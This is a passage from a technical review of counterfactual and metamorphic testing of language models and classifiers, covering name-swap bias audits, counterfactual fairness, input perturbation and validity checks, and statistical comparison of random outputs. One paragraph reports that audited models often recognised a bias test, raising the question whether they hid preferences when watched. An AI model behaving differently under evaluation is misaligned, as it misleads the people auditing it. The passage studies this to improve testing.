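| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | 2.3% |

Gao and colleagues emphasise that the gap has reversed. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only earlier model in the comparison, favoured White names, while every later model either favoured Black names or showed no significant gap.

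The results in the last column are less reassuring about the newer models. GPT-5.4-mini has almost no gap, but swapping the name changed its decisions more often than GPT-3.5-turbo's. GPT-oss-120b recommended interviews for only 13% of candidates, and more than 40% of the White-named candidates it chose would not have been chosen under the Black name. An employer who looked only at the gap would prefer either of these models to Gemma-4-31B, even though the swap changed far fewer of Gemma's decisions.

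Every pair compares a Black name with a White one, so we can't tell how many of these changes are due to race. Replacing one White name with another might change just as many decisions, and some models give varying answers even to identical inputs. A tester should measure how often decisions change in both cases. If swapping names within a group causes as many changes, the model is arbitrary about names but not necessarily biased by race, though an applicant who lost an interview over a name would still have good reason to complain.

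Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for average gaps between groups in five recent models: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. They put 40 names on each of 12 job applications, 12 credit files and 12 emergency cases. The models rated each one from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, or ranked it among four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, the models rated applications with Black names 0.047 points higher on average than those with White names (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.092), and gave them "yes" decisions 0.2 percentage points less often (−0.5 to +0.2).

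This is good evidence against large average gaps in hiring. The evidence from rankings is weaker for lending and medicine, because the study could have missed gaps of about 0.1 positions in lending and 0.2 in medicine. Being listed first raised an application's rank by 0.11 positions, an effect about as large as any group difference or larger. The results also don't show how many individual decisions changed. With only 12 applications per field, few may have been close enough to the borderline for a name to change the decision.

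The models often seemed to recognize the test. When four applications differed only in the name, every model ranked them equal. When asked later what the request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. But they also ranked applications equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties don't show whether the models were hiding a preference. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on groups of applications that varied in quality, with each race equally common at each level. The models described only 2% of these as fairness tests.

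One of their own checks shows how easily such a design can mislead. After they reworded the instructions, applications with Black names were rated about 0.4 points lower on average than those with White names, but in that sample the Black names had ended up on weaker applications. The difference disappeared once they compared names on the same applications.

With numerical outputs, the share of changed decisions also depends on the tolerance. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) stated each mortgage applicant's race and asked for an interest rate. In the simpler of its two experiments, the rate differed by race in 51% of cases, but this counts every difference, however small. A lender would also want to know how many applicants would pay noticeably more.

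### What a name signals

Names can suggest a person's class, age and region as well as race, so a model that rejects a candidate after a name change may be responding to any of these. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their design can't separate the effects of race and class. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 40 first names for each of eight combinations of race and gender, and treats the group labels as shorthand for what the names signal. Using many names reduces the influence of any single name, but it doesn't remove the effect of class if one group's names sound poorer overall. To control for class, the tester needs names from each group that people associate with the same class.

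Stating the person's race avoids this ambiguity but may produce a different response. Vohra and Ravikiran cite earlier research in which models responded more favorably when a person's group was stated than when it was implied. A model could therefore pass when the word "Black" appears in the application and fail when only the name or dialect suggests the person's race. Since real applications rarely include race, the indirect test is probably closer to actual use.

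### When the answer should change

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, tested classifiers that detect toxic comments by swapping identity terms such as "gay" and "straight" and measuring how much the score changed. One classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%, which is clearly a fault. For some other inputs, the correct answer does depend on the attribute.

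A good classifier should score "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" differently, because only the first is a common insult. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. An invariance test would wrongly count the difference in scores as a failure, and training a model to pass the test can do harm. When Garg and colleagues heavily penalised a classifier for treating the two versions of a comment differently, it missed 83 toxic comments that the original had caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these had an asymmetric counterfactual. The new classifier also caught 20 toxic comments that the original had missed, none of which had an asymmetric counterfactual.

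Garg and colleagues reduced the problem by focusing on comments that people had labelled non-toxic, since a harmless comment is less likely to become an insult when the group it mentions changes. This can still fail, as they show with "black power" and "white power", and it requires labels.

Replacing every identity term with the same placeholder let the classifier pass every swap of the terms on the list. But the classifier wrongly rated both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" as likely to be toxic, with a probability of 61% for each.

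A patient's sex can change which illnesses are likely and which tests make sense. A woman with abdominal pain may need a pregnancy test, so a model that ignored her sex would be dangerous. Testers therefore need medical advice on which differences are justified. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes a study in which Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions each and found differences by race, housing and income that had no medical justification.

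The same audit distinguishes between rating a case as less urgent than it should be and rating it as more urgent, which a simple count of changed decisions does not do. Underrating urgency can delay treatment for someone seriously ill, while overrating it mainly uses up staff time.

### What a pass leaves out

A developer could pass every one-column test by deleting the protected column, because the model can't respond to an attribute it never receives. But other columns may still reveal that attribute. Galhotra and colleagues mention the software Amazon used in 2016 to decide where to offer free same-day delivery. It didn't use race, yet it excluded minority neighbourhoods, often when every surrounding neighbourhood qualified.

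Text also contains proxies for protected attributes. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) cites evidence that details in medical notes can trigger bias in emergency triage even after explicit identifiers have been removed. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites similar findings for dialect and for résumés without names. Swapping a name leaves these proxies in place, so passing the test shows only that the name made no difference in the cases tested.

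Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, propose a stricter requirement. Changing a person's race must also change everything that race has affected, and the prediction must still stay the same. Let A be the protected attribute, X the other recorded features and U the unrecorded background factors that A doesn't affect. A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every possible output y and every other value a′ of the attribute,

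P(Ŷ with A set to a = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ = y | X = x, A = a).

To check this, the tester estimates U from the person's record, changes A, works out what X would then have been, and runs the model on the result.

In one of their examples, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. To put numbers on this, let U measure aggression, let A be 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, and let the preference for red be X = A + U. One insurer charges $100 × X and ignores race. Another charges $100 × (X − A), which equals $100 × U. For a member of the group with U = 2, the prices are:

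| Input | Price from X alone | Price from X and A |
|---|---|---|
| The actual driver (A = 1, X = 3) | $300 | $200 |
| Only race changed (A = 0, X = 3) | $300 | $300 |
| Race and its effect changed (A = 0, X = 2) | $200 | $200 |

The first insurer passes the simple test but charges this driver $100 more because of race, while the second fails it but is counterfactually fair. If a model's output isn't random, a violation therefore shows that the model responds to the attribute, but not that anyone is worse off because of their race.

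The stricter test is much harder to run, because the tester must know what race affects and by how much. Kusner and colleagues admit that data can't fully confirm such a causal model, since infinitely many models fit the same observations. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) makes the related objection that someone must first choose which alternative worlds to consider. Two careful testers could choose differently and reach opposite conclusions about the same lender.

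In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt (2022) argues that the extra work gains little, because a counterfactually fair algorithm also gives each group the same average outcome, and an algorithm with equal averages needs only a trivial change to become counterfactually fair. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024) replies that equal averages don't determine how the model would treat an individual whose race had been different. He argues that for any model with equal averages, someone can find a causal explanation of the data under which the model is unfair. Silva makes a convincing case that the two definitions differ, but his reply also shows how much a judgment of fairness depends on the causal model.

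The law can make the choice of test matter in practice. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial technology company, found that women paid higher interest rates than equally risky men. A model that used race and gender could have reduced the differences between groups, but according to the audit, US law forbids lenders to use such a model.

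## How the changed inputs are produced and checked

Some tests change only one known word, such as the name on a job application. Many others need a whole sentence reworded, and the software that rewords it may change the meaning without anyone noticing. The tester therefore has to choose how to produce the changed inputs and then check them.

### Ways of rewriting a text

The table gives, for each common method, one change that keeps the meaning and one that doesn't.

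| Method | Valid change | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Character noise | "good for purpose" → "good for purpoes" | "good" → "god" |
| Synonym list | "tallest building" → "highest building" | "tallest player" → "highest player" |
| Rule-based rewriting | "The chef burned the soup" → "The soup was burned by the chef" | "Everyone here speaks two languages" → "Two languages are spoken by everyone here" |
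| Masked-word replacement | "The food was good" → "The meal was good" | "The food was good" → "The food was bad" |
| Back-translation | "The flight was an hour late" → "The flight was delayed by an hour" | "She is a doctor" → "He is a doctor" |
| Paraphrase by a language model | "Is there anywhere to park?" → "Is parking available?" | A question about "you" → a question about "it" |

Character noise imitates typing mistakes, scanning errors or spellings such as "m33t" for "meet". A short function can produce it, and even slight noise can reveal a fault. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) give an example from *LLMORPH*, a testing tool. GPT-4o was asked to name features that glaciers form, using only a passage which states that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque. It correctly answered "unknown", but after the tool added extra spaces, it answered "cirque". More edits increase the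 risk that the text becomes unreadable. In an example from *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing* (Hyun, Ali and Babar, 2025), many deletions turn the review "All good for purpose" into "All od fr purpe", which a person might not understand either.

A synonym list ignores context, so it can replace "tallest" with "highest" in a question about basketball players, where the word doesn't fit, as well as in one about buildings. Whether a swap is valid also depends on which output the test compares. Replacing "great" with "superb" in a hotel review should leave a "positive" label unchanged but may rightly raise a sentiment score.

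Rule-based rewriting applies fixed patterns, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one or moving a "because" clause to the front. The tester knows exactly what each rule does, but a rule can produce awkward sentences or shift the meaning. For example, after the change in the table, a reader may think that everyone speaks the same two languages.

In masked-word replacement, the software hides a word and has a model such as RoBERTa fill the gap, much as CheckList does to suggest words for its templates. A word and its opposite often fit the same gap equally well. One of the translation relations in Cho and colleagues' catalogue allows for this by requiring only that the two translations have a similar structure.

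Back-translation translates the text into another language and back, which loses any distinction the other language doesn't make. Turkish, for instance, has one pronoun for both "he" and "she", so "she" may come back as "he".

A large language model can paraphrase a text from an instruction and a few examples. Cho and colleagues used this for their more complex changes because the results are consistently grammatical. But fluent text can make mistakes harder to spot. In *NLP Verification* (2024), two annotators rated a pair of questions as highly similar but agreed that the correct label had changed. The original ended with "does that make you a computer or an actual human?" and the paraphrase with "does that make it a machine or a person". The original is about the system being addressed, while the paraphrase is about computers in general.

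### How often the meaning survives

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021), 20 people compared altered texts with the originals. Where the researchers expected no change in meaning, 94% of the altered texts were understandable and meant the same. Where they thought the meaning might change, 49% no longer made sense. A similar study of medical text, *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text* (2021), found that 87% of the altered samples in one set kept their meaning. In another set, only 30% did, and 40% were unintelligible. A tester therefore can't assume that one kind of noise preserves meaning because another kind does.

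The results are worse for attacks that search for word swaps until the model fails. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), people rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Two attack methods, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, averaged 3.28 and 2.70, well below the proposed minimum of 4. This is partly expected, because a swap that changes the meaning is also more likely to change the model's output.

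Invalid changes are more common among violations than among tests as a whole, because they are more likely to change the model's output. Suppose 94% of 1,000 changes are valid, and the model's output changes in 10% of the valid pairs and 80% of the invalid ones. The result is 94 real violations and 48 false alarms, so about a third of the reported violations are false, although only 6% of the changes were invalid.

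### Checks on validity

Human review is the most direct check, but reviewers need to be asked the right question, because "Do these mean the same?" and "Should these get the same label?" can have different answers, as the example about computers shows. Reviewers also disagree with each other. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) had people judge 383 altered texts and found only moderate agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

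Checking by people is slow and expensive, so testers often use software to filter the changes. *AEON* (2022) reports that existing tools produced many test cases with altered meanings or unnatural wording, and proposes an automatic quality score in response. A common filter converts the original and changed texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and rejects the pair if the numbers are too far apart. This works well for garbled text but less well when a word is replaced with its opposite, because words like "good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts and can get similar numbers.

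An entailment model estimates the probability that one text follows from another. Chen and Besenk apply it in both directions and take the lower value:

score = min(P(x′ follows from x), P(x follows from x′)).

Checking the second direction catches lost information. "The room was small and dirty" implies "The room was small", but not the reverse. Chen and Besenk also measure how well GPT-2, another language model, predicts each text. They reject a change that makes the text much harder to predict, since this suggests unnatural wording.

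They accept any entailment score above 0.08, which is a very low bar. One of their examples changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". The changed sentence scores 0.65 and also passes the check on wording, but its correct label in a sentiment test has arguably changed from positive to negative.

A language model can also judge whether two texts mean the same thing. *perturber* (2026), a service that alters text, used Llama-3.3-70B to judge 313 pairs. This model is stronger than the one that made the changes. The developers also measured how much of each text had changed, because a judge would approve an exact copy too. These checks exposed two defects in the service, but the judge also gave low marks to valid rewrites of structured data, apparently because it treated a change in structure as a change in meaning.

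### What the filters get wrong

Chen and Besenk compared the entailment check with human judgments of 297 texts. The check accepted 189, and people agreed that 179 of these (94.7%) kept the correct label. But people thought that 66 of the 108 rejected texts kept it too, so the check discarded 27% of the changes they considered valid. Some of these may have been the most useful ones, since unusual wording that causes errors in the entailment model may well cause errors in the tested model too.

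The check on wording had the opposite problem, rejecting only 29 of 95 texts that people found unnatural. As a result, the two checks together passed too many texts produced by crude methods. When the software inserted a misleading word at a random place, 31.4% of the texts passed both checks, but people found only 8.6% both natural and correctly labelled. At most about a quarter of the texts that passed could therefore have been valid.

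A filter can also make the same mistakes as the tested model. Suppose the filter and the tested model both treat "not bad" as negative. If the tester changes "The hotel was good" to "The hotel was not bad", the tested model wrongly switches its label to negative. The test should catch this error, but the filter rejects the pair because it classifies the two sentences as different in meaning. If both models instead ignore the word "hardly", the filter accepts "The staff were hardly helpful" as a paraphrase of "The staff were helpful", the tested model labels both positive, and the test records a pass.

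A similar problem arises when a model rewrites its own test inputs, because its paraphrases may favour wording that it handles well, which would make the test too easy. Cho and colleagues' tool uses the tested model to rewrite inputs by default, though the user can choose another. Using a different model reduces this risk, but two models trained on much the same text may still make the same mistakes.

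### Where relations come from

A wrong relation can invalidate every test based on it, whereas an invalid paraphrase affects only one test. Experts traditionally worked out relations from their knowledge of the task. Testers of language software can now also start from the catalogue of 191 relations, and since about 2023 researchers have used language models to propose new ones.

Zheng and colleagues describe several tools. Some read requirements documents or tax law and turn the rules into relations. Others start from existing software. MR-Scout searches developers' tests for relations they already contain, such as that making text bold doesn't change its content. *MR-Coupler* (2026) finds pairs of functions that are closely connected in the code and uses a language model to propose a relation between them. In a shopping program, for example, adding an item and then removing it should leave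 the basket unchanged. The tool then runs the resulting tests on versions of the program with planted bugs.

Developers sometimes write down a single pair of inputs, such as a date and the following day, without the general rule that connects them. MR-Adopt uses a language model to infer the rule and write code that applies it to other inputs. It produced usable code in more than 72% of such cases.

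The proposals still need checking. In an early trial on nine systems, ChatGPT suggested some correct relations, but many others were vague, unjustified or wrong. In a larger study of 37 systems, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 proposed correct relations that human testers had missed, along with wrong ones that sounded plausible. More guidance seems to help. For a program used in thermal-hydraulic safety design, one method gave the language model instructions for checking its own proposals and revised the prompts after expert feedback. The method found all 44 relations experts had identified and 24 more.

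Another weakness of relations inferred from code is that they describe what the program does, which may include its bugs. If a shopping program wrongly charges for removed items, a language model that reads the code might propose a relation that expects the charge, and the program would pass the test. A trained classifier has no readable code for its task, so the tester would have to infer relations from something else, such as the instructions given to the people who labelled its training data.

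### Searching for a good set of tests

A tester with many relations may not have the resources to run them all. Hyun and colleagues started with 240 relations and allowed up to four changes to the same text. There are about 135 million ways to choose four relations from 240, even ignoring their order. They therefore used genetic algorithms, which improve a population of candidates over many rounds, to look for small groups of tests that produce many violations while using few resources.

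Each candidate is a group of 3 to 30 tests. The search works as follows:

1. Create 100 groups at random.
2. Run each group on 50 texts and record the violation rate and the number of tokens (short pieces of text) that the model processes.
3. Multiply the violation rate by the similarity between the original and altered texts.
4. Favour the better groups, and combine parts of two groups to make new ones.
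5. Randomly add, remove or replace tests, or join and split combinations of changes.
6. Repeat for up to 1,200 rounds.

The third step is meant to penalise changes that garble the text. In Hyun and colleagues' example, a test with a violation rate of 0.33 and a similarity of 0.87 scores 0.29, while one with a violation rate of 0.68 and a similarity of 0.11 scores 0.07.

Hyun and colleagues compared four genetic algorithms with a random search that generated 100 new groups in every round and kept the best group so far. Single-GA combines violations and cost into one score with equal weights. The other three, NSGA-II, SPEA2 and MOEA/D, treat them as separate goals and search for good compromises. They ran each algorithm 30 times on two tasks, sentiment analysis and summarisation, with Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B.

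All four algorithms beat random search on both tasks and both models. MOEA/D scored best, followed by Single-GA. But MOEA/D took about 13 to 19 hours per run on sentiment analysis, while the others took 4 to 6, and it took nearly ten times as long as the others on summarisation. It also found a narrower range of trade-offs on summarisation, so a tester who wants more variety might prefer NSGA-II.

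The comparison with random search may favor the genetic algorithms. According to the published pseudocode, random search kept the group with the highest adjusted violation rate, regardless of the number of tokens. Some of the genetic algorithms' advantage may therefore come from reducing the number of tokens, which random search was not set up to do.

Replacing letters with digits (as in "m33t"), adding random words and substituting synonyms all appeared in the best groups for every algorithm, task and model. Hyun and colleagues call these three changes "silver bullet" relations. Combinations of changes made up only about a third of the tests the genetic algorithms selected, so single changes were often enough.

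These results don't establish that the three changes find the most real faults. The search favors changes that produce violations, and only the similarity score protects against false alarms. For example, an added word may belong in the summary, and a synonym may change the text's sentiment. Some combinations also mixed changes that should preserve the output with changes that should alter it, such as replacing a word with its opposite. In those cases, Hyun and colleagues used text similarity to decide which result to expect, so the expected relation was partly a guess.

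One run of the search used about 3.5 million tokens. That makes sense if a team will reuse the selected tests on many versions of a model, but probably not for a single evaluation.

### Choosing the words to change

Chen and Besenk reduce wasted tests in a different way, by changing the words that most influence the model's prediction. The method they found most effective, occlusion, hides one word at a time and measures how much the model's score for its prediction drops:

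importance of a word = score for the full text − score without the word.

A language model, gpt-oss-20b, then weakens or removes the most important word, or inserts a misleading word taken from texts that the tested model had misclassified. If the altered text passes the entailment and wording checks and the prediction changes, Chen and Besenk count the case as a verified failure.

They tested four small classifiers on movie reviews, news topics and reports about software on GitHub. They used only texts that the classifiers had labelled correctly. This requires labels, but it means that every genuine violation is an error on the altered text. They compared the language model's rewrites with simpler edits and occlusion with a random choice of word:

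| Change | Verified failures, % of altered texts |
|---|---|
| Language model weakens or removes a word chosen by occlusion | 4.63 |
| Language model weakens or removes a random word | 3.91 |
| Software deletes a word | 1.48 |
| Language model inserts a misleading word, guided by occlusion | 2.76 |
| Language model inserts a misleading word, without guidance | 2.67 |
| Software puts a misleading word at the start | 2.20 |
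| Software inserts a misleading word at a random place | 1.15 |

Chen and Besenk report that their method finds 2.30 times as many verified failures as the simpler edits. Most of this gain comes from having a language model rewrite the text. When the language model weakened or removed a word, choosing that word by occlusion raised the rate by about 18%, from 3.91% to 4.63%. Occlusion made no significant difference to insertions. Inserting words with a language model was also not significantly better than putting a misleading word at the start.

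Deleting the most important word from movie reviews changed the DistilBERT classifier's prediction in 17.57% of cases, but only 1.71% also passed the checks. Most of the rest were probably invalid, since a review that loses the word "superb" may no longer be clearly positive. The entailment check also rejects many valid changes, though, so the true failure rate could be higher than 1.71%.

The language model's rewrites are also slow. Producing and checking one took 4.71 seconds on average, compared with 0.22 seconds for a simple edit. At the average failure rates, finding one verified failure takes about 127 seconds with guided rewrites and 14 seconds with simple edits. Simple edits are therefore better if computing time is scarce. The rewrites may be worth the wait if people have to read every failure, because reviewers found 74% of the rewrites that weakened or removed a word to be valid,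 compared with 19% of simple deletions.

The failures can also show what a classifier has learned. Removing "(AFP)", the name of a news agency, from a headline about European stocks changed the predicted topic. The classifier had apparently learned from its training data which agencies tend to cover which topics, much as the earlier classifier had learned to associate "Denver" with complaints.

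## How outputs are compared when models are random or answer in free text

A script can compare two labels in one line, but comparison is harder when a model answers in sentences or gives a different answer each time it runs. In both cases, a test may report violations that the transformation didn't cause, even if every changed input is valid.

### Labels and numbers

Testers usually compare labels by exact match, which can exaggerate small changes in the model's score and hide large ones. For the lender that approves applicants who score 0.60 or above, a move from 0.601 to 0.599 switches the decision, while a much larger fall can leave it unchanged. Comparing decisions shows who would lose a loan, while comparing scores shows how strongly the model responds to the change. CheckList's 0.1 tolerance keeps a small score change from counting as a failure when it switches the label, but it doesn't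 catch a large change that leaves the label the same.

Comparing numeric outputs requires a tolerance, which can be a fixed amount or a share of the original value. Giskard's *Metamorphic tests*, the documentation of a tool for testing models, describes a relative tolerance of 10%. A house price estimate that moves from $300,000 to $320,000 would pass. A relative tolerance works badly for values near zero, since a temperature forecast that moves from 0.5° to 0.6° would fail.

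The tool also needs a threshold for the share of outputs that must stay the same. By default, an invariance test passes if more than half do. A model that changed its decision for 49% of men when the tester switched their recorded gender would therefore pass, so most testers will want a much higher threshold.

### Answers in free text

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, contains a good test case for comparing free text. A language model responded to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. It gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 responses and as "New York City" in the other eight. Both are right because Queens is part of New York City.

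The table gives a pair of answers that each common method is likely to misjudge.

| Method | Two answers | Likely result | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| String match | "Queens, New York" and "New York City" | Different | Compatible |
| Extracting the final number | "5 miles" and "5 kilometres" | Same | Different |
| Embedding similarity | "Take this medicine with food" and "Do not take this medicine with food" | Same | Different |
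| Entailment in both directions | "He was born in 1918" and "He was born in May 1918" | Different | Compatible |
| Language model as judge | Two long itineraries that differ only in when the last ferry leaves | Same | Different |

String matching works for answers such as "yes" and "no", especially if the script first converts them to lowercase and strips punctuation. For longer answers, the script can extract the relevant part, such as the last number or whatever follows the word "Answer". Multiple-choice answers are the easiest to compare because each is a single letter, which is why *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) uses them. But if the test reorders the options, the script must compare the chosen options themselves, not their letters.

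Embedding similarity is the comparison of number lists that testers also use to filter changed inputs. If a and b are the lists for the two answers, the usual measure is

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖),

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. A single "not" may hardly change it. The tester also has to choose a cut-off, as Cho and colleagues did with their similarity thresholds, and a stricter one catches more real differences but raises more false alarms.

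Requiring entailment in both directions works well for paraphrased inputs, which should contain the same information. It is often too strict for answers, because one correct answer can be more detailed than another. Counting only contradictions as failures, as with "son" and "successor", would accept both answers about Feynman's birthplace, but it would also accept an answer as vague as "somewhere in the United States".

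A language model used as a judge can match "90 minutes" with "1.5 hours", which the simpler methods may miss. It is more reliable when asked a narrow question, such as whether both itineraries give the same time for the last ferry, than when asked whether two long texts mean the same thing. The judge is itself a model, so the tester can run an invariance test on it by swapping the order of the two answers, which should not change its verdict.

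The tester should check any comparison method on a sample of pairs of answers that people have compared by hand. The sample needs both matching and differing pairs, because a method that labels every pair "the same" makes no mistakes on the matching ones.

### Differences that occur without any change

A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens.

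Suppose a model answers a question with A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and a paraphrase leaves these probabilities exactly the same. The tester runs each version once. The answers differ if the first is A and the second is B, or the reverse, so

probability of different answers = (0.9 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.18.

The test reports violations in 18% of pairs even though the paraphrase had no effect. If the model answered A 70% of the time, the figure would be 42%.

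These violations are still evidence of errors. If A is correct, the model is wrong 10% of the time on each version, and the two error rates add up to 20%, which is consistent with the earlier bound. But the model is unreliable rather than sensitive to wording, so training it on paraphrases would address the wrong problem.

When answers are long and the comparison is strict, almost every pair can differ. The 1,000 responses about Feynman came in 80 versions, and the most common version appeared only 78 times. Two responses picked at random would therefore differ in wording at least 92% of the time, and a string match would count each difference as a violation even though the prompt was the same. Comparing only the birthplaces would reduce the violation rate to 2 × 0.992 × 0.008, or about 1.6%, and treating the two birthplaces as compatible would reduce it to zero.

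### Unchanged-input baselines

The tester can measure this background variation by running the unchanged input twice and counting how often the outputs differ. Cho and colleagues included a rerun experiment, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, call such a control "not optional". They tested whether a model predicts a different next token when the computer processes a text alongside 31 others. They first ran each text alone twice and found no differences. Running it with the others changed 62 of 32,640 predictions, and the control let them attribute those changes to the grouping.

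If the baseline isn't zero, the tester needs one for the follow-up input as well. Let p be the probability of answer A on the source input and q the probability on the follow-up input, with B as the only other answer. The expected rates of disagreement are:

- source against follow-up: p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)
- source against itself: 2p(1 − p)
- follow-up against itself: 2q(1 − q)

Subtracting the average of the two baselines from the first rate leaves (p − q)², which is zero only if the change has no effect on the probabilities.

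Suppose p is 0.90 and q is 0.78. The violation rate is 27.6%, and the baselines are 18.0% and 34.3%, which average 26.2%. The violation rate exceeds that average by about 1.4 percentage points, or (0.90 − 0.78)². Swapping the two inputs leaves the violation rate at 27.6% but raises the source baseline from 18.0% to 34.3%. A tester who measured only the source baseline would then wrongly conclude that the change had no effect.

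The example also shows that single-run pairs detect moderate effects poorly. A 12-point shift in the model's answers adds only 1.4 points to the violation rate, so running each input many times and comparing p and q directly is better.

One way to use repeated runs is to take the most common answer. With five runs on each input and a 90% chance of A on both, the majority answers differ only 1.7% of the time, compared with 18% for a single run on each. But a majority vote can hide a real difference. If the model answered A in 29 of 30 runs on the original input and 16 of 30 on the changed input, the majority answer would be A both times, even though a single run would be much less likely to return A on the changed input.

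Using the same random seed for both runs helps only with very short answers. If the whole answer is one token and the software draws the same random number for both inputs, identical probabilities produce the same answer. Longer answers may soon diverge, and the random numbers then no longer apply to the same choices.

### Comparing two distributions

Suppose the model answers A in 90 of 100 runs on the source input and 78 of 100 on the follow-up input. Overall, 84% of the answers are A. The two-proportion z-test divides the gap by the amount of variation expected if both inputs had the same probability:

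z = (0.90 − 0.78) / √(0.84 × 0.16 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 2.3.

The corresponding p-value is about 0.02, so a gap at least this large would occur in about 2% of such experiments if the change had no effect. For a directional expectation test that forbids a fall in A, only falls count against the model, so the p-value is about 0.01. The tester must choose the direction before seeing the results.

This is an example of statistical metamorphic testing, which Ralph Guderlei and Johannes Mayer introduced in 2007. Yoo, in *Metamorphic Testing of Stochastic Optimisation*, sets out the procedure:

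1. Make a follow-up input from the source input.
2. Run the program N times on each.
3. Use a statistical test to compare the two sets of outputs.
4. Report a probable fault if the test rejects the hypothesis that their averages are equal.

Guderlei and Mayer had tried the method only on a program that computes a standard statistical function. Yoo applied it to a program that uses randomness to choose features for a product's next version within a budget. Reordering the list of features should not affect the quality of the plans the program finds. Yoo warns that an optimisation program may pass on one planning problem and fail on another, so a tester needs many source inputs as well as many runs.

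A model that always rates a job application 5 out of 10 has the same average as one that rates it 1 half the time and 9 the other half, so comparing averages alone would miss the difference. In *Testing Randomized Software by Means of Statistical Hypothesis Tests*, Guderlei, Mayer and colleagues (2007) therefore also compare how widely the outputs vary.

They also distinguish between rejecting a correct program and passing a faulty one. They consider passing a faulty program much more serious, and say earlier work had controlled only one mistake or the other. The usual p-value cut-off of 0.05 limits how often a test rejects a correct program, but how often it passes a faulty one depends largely on the number of runs. With 100 runs on each input, a test with this cut-off would miss a true fall in the share of A answers from 90% to 78% more than a third of the time. With 30 runs on each, even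 an observed fall from 27 A answers to 23 gives a p-value of only about 0.17.

A tester can get a high p-value by running the model too few times, so a high p-value is not evidence that the model passed. In an equivalence test, the tester instead chooses the largest acceptable difference, and the model passes only if the data rule out anything larger. Giskard offers equivalence tests that by default allow the average prediction to move by up to 0.1 in either direction.

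For example, a model that answers A in 90 of 100 runs on one input and 88 of 100 on the other would pass with a margin of 10 percentage points, because the 90% confidence interval for the fall runs from about −5 to 9 points. With 30 runs each, even a model that answers A 27 times on both inputs would not pass, because the interval would extend to about 13 points either way. Giskard's tests average over many inputs, so they can also miss changes in opposite directions that cancel out, much as the callback gap does for names on job applications.

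### Random training

Training from random weights causes the same difficulty. Dwarakanath and colleagues avoided it by fixing the random seed and not using graphics processors. Rehman and Izurieta (2025), in *Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems*, instead trained 30 networks on original chest X-rays and 30 on altered ones, then compared their predictions for the same patients. They altered the X-rays in seven ways, including blurring them slightly, mirroring them and adding a small rectangle near the edge of the image.

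Researchers planted seven bugs in each of two programs that detect pneumonia, and the tests caught six in each. The method of comparing outputs had little effect on the total number of bugs caught, but it greatly changed how many each relation caught. When images were turned upside down, comparing the majority labels caught none of the first program's bugs, while comparing the average probabilities caught five.

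Both programs had one bug that no relation caught. It made every trained network give every image the same label and probabilities, much like the always-positive classifier, so more runs would not have helped.

### Many relations and many follow-ups

Rehman and Izurieta used a cut-off of 0.05 for each relation. If seven such tests were independent, a correct program would fail at least one of them about 30% of the time (1 − 0.95⁷). When a bug violates only one relation, the violation might therefore be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for four of the bugs in the first program, which violated all seven relations when Rehman and Izurieta compared probabilities.

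The problem gets worse with more relations. A tester who ran all 191 relations in Cho and colleagues' catalogue at a cut-off of 0.05 should expect nine or ten false results from a model that satisfied every one. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the cut-off by the number of tests. With seven relations, the cut-off becomes about 0.007, so the earlier p-value of 0.02 would no longer be significant.

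Bonferroni's correction makes even one false result unlikely, but it also misses more real faults. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false results among those reported. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

p-value ≤ (its position / number of tests) × 0.05,

then reports that result and all those before it. Suppose ten relations give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019 and six values above 0.05. Bonferroni's cut-off is 0.005, so the tester reports two violations. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, the fourth value is below its limit of 0.020, so the tester reports four. This is reasonable if someone will examine each result anyway, while Bonferroni suits a test whose failure would block a release.

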